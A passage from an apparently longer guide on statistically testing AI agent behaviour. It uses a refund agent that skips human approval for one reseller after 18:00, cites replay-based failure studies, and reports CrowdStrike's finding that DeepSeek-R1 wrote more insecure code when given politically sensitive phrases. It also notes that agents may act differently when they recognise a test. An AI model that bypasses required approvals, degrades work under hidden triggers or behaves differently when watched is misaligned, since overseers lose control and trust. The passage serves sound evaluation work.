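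To distinguish these explanations, a tester can rerun matched cases in the sandbox. The tester takes 40 of R's evening cases and makes four versions of each, which differ only in the reseller's name and the time of receipt. Running every version five times averages out some of the agent's randomness and gives 200 runs per version. The expected number of skips depends on the explanation:

| Version | Name and hour matter | Account and hour matter | Unanswered approvals matter |
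|---|---|---|---|
| R, 19:00 | 180 | 180 | 2 |
| K, 19:00 | 2 | 180 | 2 |
| R, noon | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| K, noon | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The skips disappear in the last column because the sandbox answers every approval request immediately. A tester could easily mistake this for proof that the agent is fine. The tester would have to make the sandbox approver stop answering, and would then see skips in all four versions.

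The tester should compare the versions case by case. An exact McNemar test compares two versions using only the cases in which the agent skipped approval under one version but not the other. If the change has no effect, the skip is equally likely to occur under either version. Six such cases, all with the skip under the same version, give a p-value of 0.03. Before running the test, the tester should combine the five repeats of each case into one result, such as whether the agent skipped approval in most of them, because the repeats aren't independent.

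One run per version isn't enough. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration, and setting the model's randomness to zero didn't remove the gap. They calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark, and a 1-point improvement about 36. The refund rule predicts a difference of 89 points, so it needs far fewer runs.

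*ACED-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents gather and use causal evidence, shows how misleading a single comparison can be. It changes one part of the set-up at a time and compares results on the same cases with the exact McNemar test. It also repeats some runs with nothing changed. In one repeat, one of GPT-6.1 Sol's two scores fell from 43% to 22% (p = 0.003). This was the most extreme of several such comparisons, but someone who had changed a word in the instructions between those two runs would probably have attributed the drop to that change. The refund tester should therefore also run the unchanged version in several separate batches.

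### Intervening in recorded runs

One can keep a case's first steps and change what comes next instead of rerunning the whole case. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this to test explanations of why a team of agents failed. A language model divides the log into separate attempts at the task, suggests which step went wrong in each, and writes a correction to the plan or to an instruction. The software then restores the state just before that step, inserts the correction and lets the agents continue. It does this three times for each correction.

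On two sets of difficult web and research tasks, 17.6% of the corrected attempts succeeded. The figure was 27.5% on easier research tasks and 49% on mathematics problems. Ma and colleagues count an explanation as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. They count it as refuted if the agents carried out the correction in at least two runs but made little progress, and as partly validated if they made more progress without succeeding. The rest are inconclusive:

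| Tasks | Corrected attempts | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

Many results were inconclusive because the agents couldn't carry out the correction. In one case, the software instructed the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent's tool could scroll only one page at a time. After the researchers added a tool that could make the jump and improved the handling of PDF files, three of the inconclusive cases became solvable.

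A successful run after a correction does not prove that the correction worked, because the run might have succeeded without it. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem using SymTrace, a replay tool that records every response from the model and its tools. During a replay, SymTrace returns the recorded responses up to a chosen step, checking that each request matches the original, and then lets the agents continue live.

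The researchers collected 536 failures from three multi-agent systems on 200 web tasks. Starting again from scratch reproduced the same failure in 68.0% of attempts, and replaying up to the failed step reproduced it in 80.8%. Replay's advantage was about 10 percentage points when it reused two or three steps and 26 points when it reused nine or more. Even with an identical beginning, about one in five replays did not reproduce the failure. The model's later choices varied, and so did the websites. In one replay, Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered the first time.

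The repair results were:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again without guidance | 3 | 6.9% |
| Start again with the agents' own criticism | 3 | 4.3% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Intervene at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.2% |

The last method selected the step by its symptoms and also used instructions suited to them, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two helped. Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. In one "repair", the agents were asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. They never found the data but guessed the accepted answer of 30% from general knowledge.

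Both studies use replay to find which step caused a failure, not which attribute of the input triggered it, but replay would also suit the refund experiment. The tester could replay case 4711 up to the order lookup, change R to K in the result, and let the agent continue. The change has to come where the reseller first appears, because if the replay continued to the end of the policy check, the agent's recorded reasoning might already mention R, and that mention would remain after the name was changed.

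### CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a large experiment of this kind, with one phrase changed at a time. The security company gave 50 coding tasks to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. To the model's instructions, it added irrelevant phrases about who the code was for, such as "for a financial institution" or "run by Uyghurs". Running each task five times with each of 121 wordings took 30,250 requests. The model only wrote code and didn't act as an agent with tools.

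Without any added phrase, 19% of the responses contained vulnerable code. When the added phrase described an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike also found statistically significant increases for mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. A language model assessed the code, and its assessment of whether the code was vulnerable matched a human's in 91% of 85 responses.

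Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked the most striking result, because it published no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. A rough calculation supports the concern. Each wording has 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 of them. If the baseline also rests on 250 responses, a simple test that treats all responses as independent gives a p-value of about 0.03. With about 120 wordings to compare with the baseline, chance alone would produce around six p-values below 0.05, and a Bonferroni correction would require one below 0.0004. A test that paired the responses by task might give a stronger result.

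The evidence supports a general effect more strongly than it supports the 27.2% figure. The phrases with significant increases concern subjects that CrowdStrike expected to be sensitive, and a smaller version of the model often showed even larger differences. One could check the Tibet figure by running only that wording and the baseline wording on new tasks. Detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% with 80% probability would take roughly 410 independent responses for each wording.

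CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause. It thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to write insecure code, and suggests that training on political values may have given these words negative associations for the model. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. CrowdStrike doesn't explain how it counted these refusals, and counting them as safe would lower the measured rate of insecure code.

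With a ratio of about 1.4, this trigger would be very weak compared with the refund rule, whose ratio is 90, and a decision tree's majority vote would hide it.

### When the search finds nothing

Suppose the refund log contained no skipped approvals at all. How much this rules out depends on how many cases met the condition in question. The highest skip rate still compatible with no skips, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n):

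| Cases without a skip | Highest plausible skip rate |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 100 from reseller R after 18:00 | 3% |
| 5 from a small reseller after 18:00 | 45% |
| None from a reseller that joined last week | No limit |

A log with no deviations can therefore be strong evidence about how the agent behaves on average but almost no evidence about rare cases. The limits also assume that cases are independent and that the agent doesn't change.

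If mining finds skips but no rule behind them, the skips may be random, the log may lack the attribute that matters, or there may be too few cases. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), on evaluating agents that test computer security, warns that with few repeats, a non-significant result may reflect low statistical power and shouldn't count as evidence of no difference. With only two evening cases from R, one skip and one approval would be weak evidence for or against a rule.

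A sandbox test can rule out more because the tester controls the number of runs. If the agent got approval in all 200 runs with R at 19:00, a skip rate above 1.5% would be implausible under those conditions. But the sandbox may differ from the real system in an important way, such as having an approver who always answers, and the agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.
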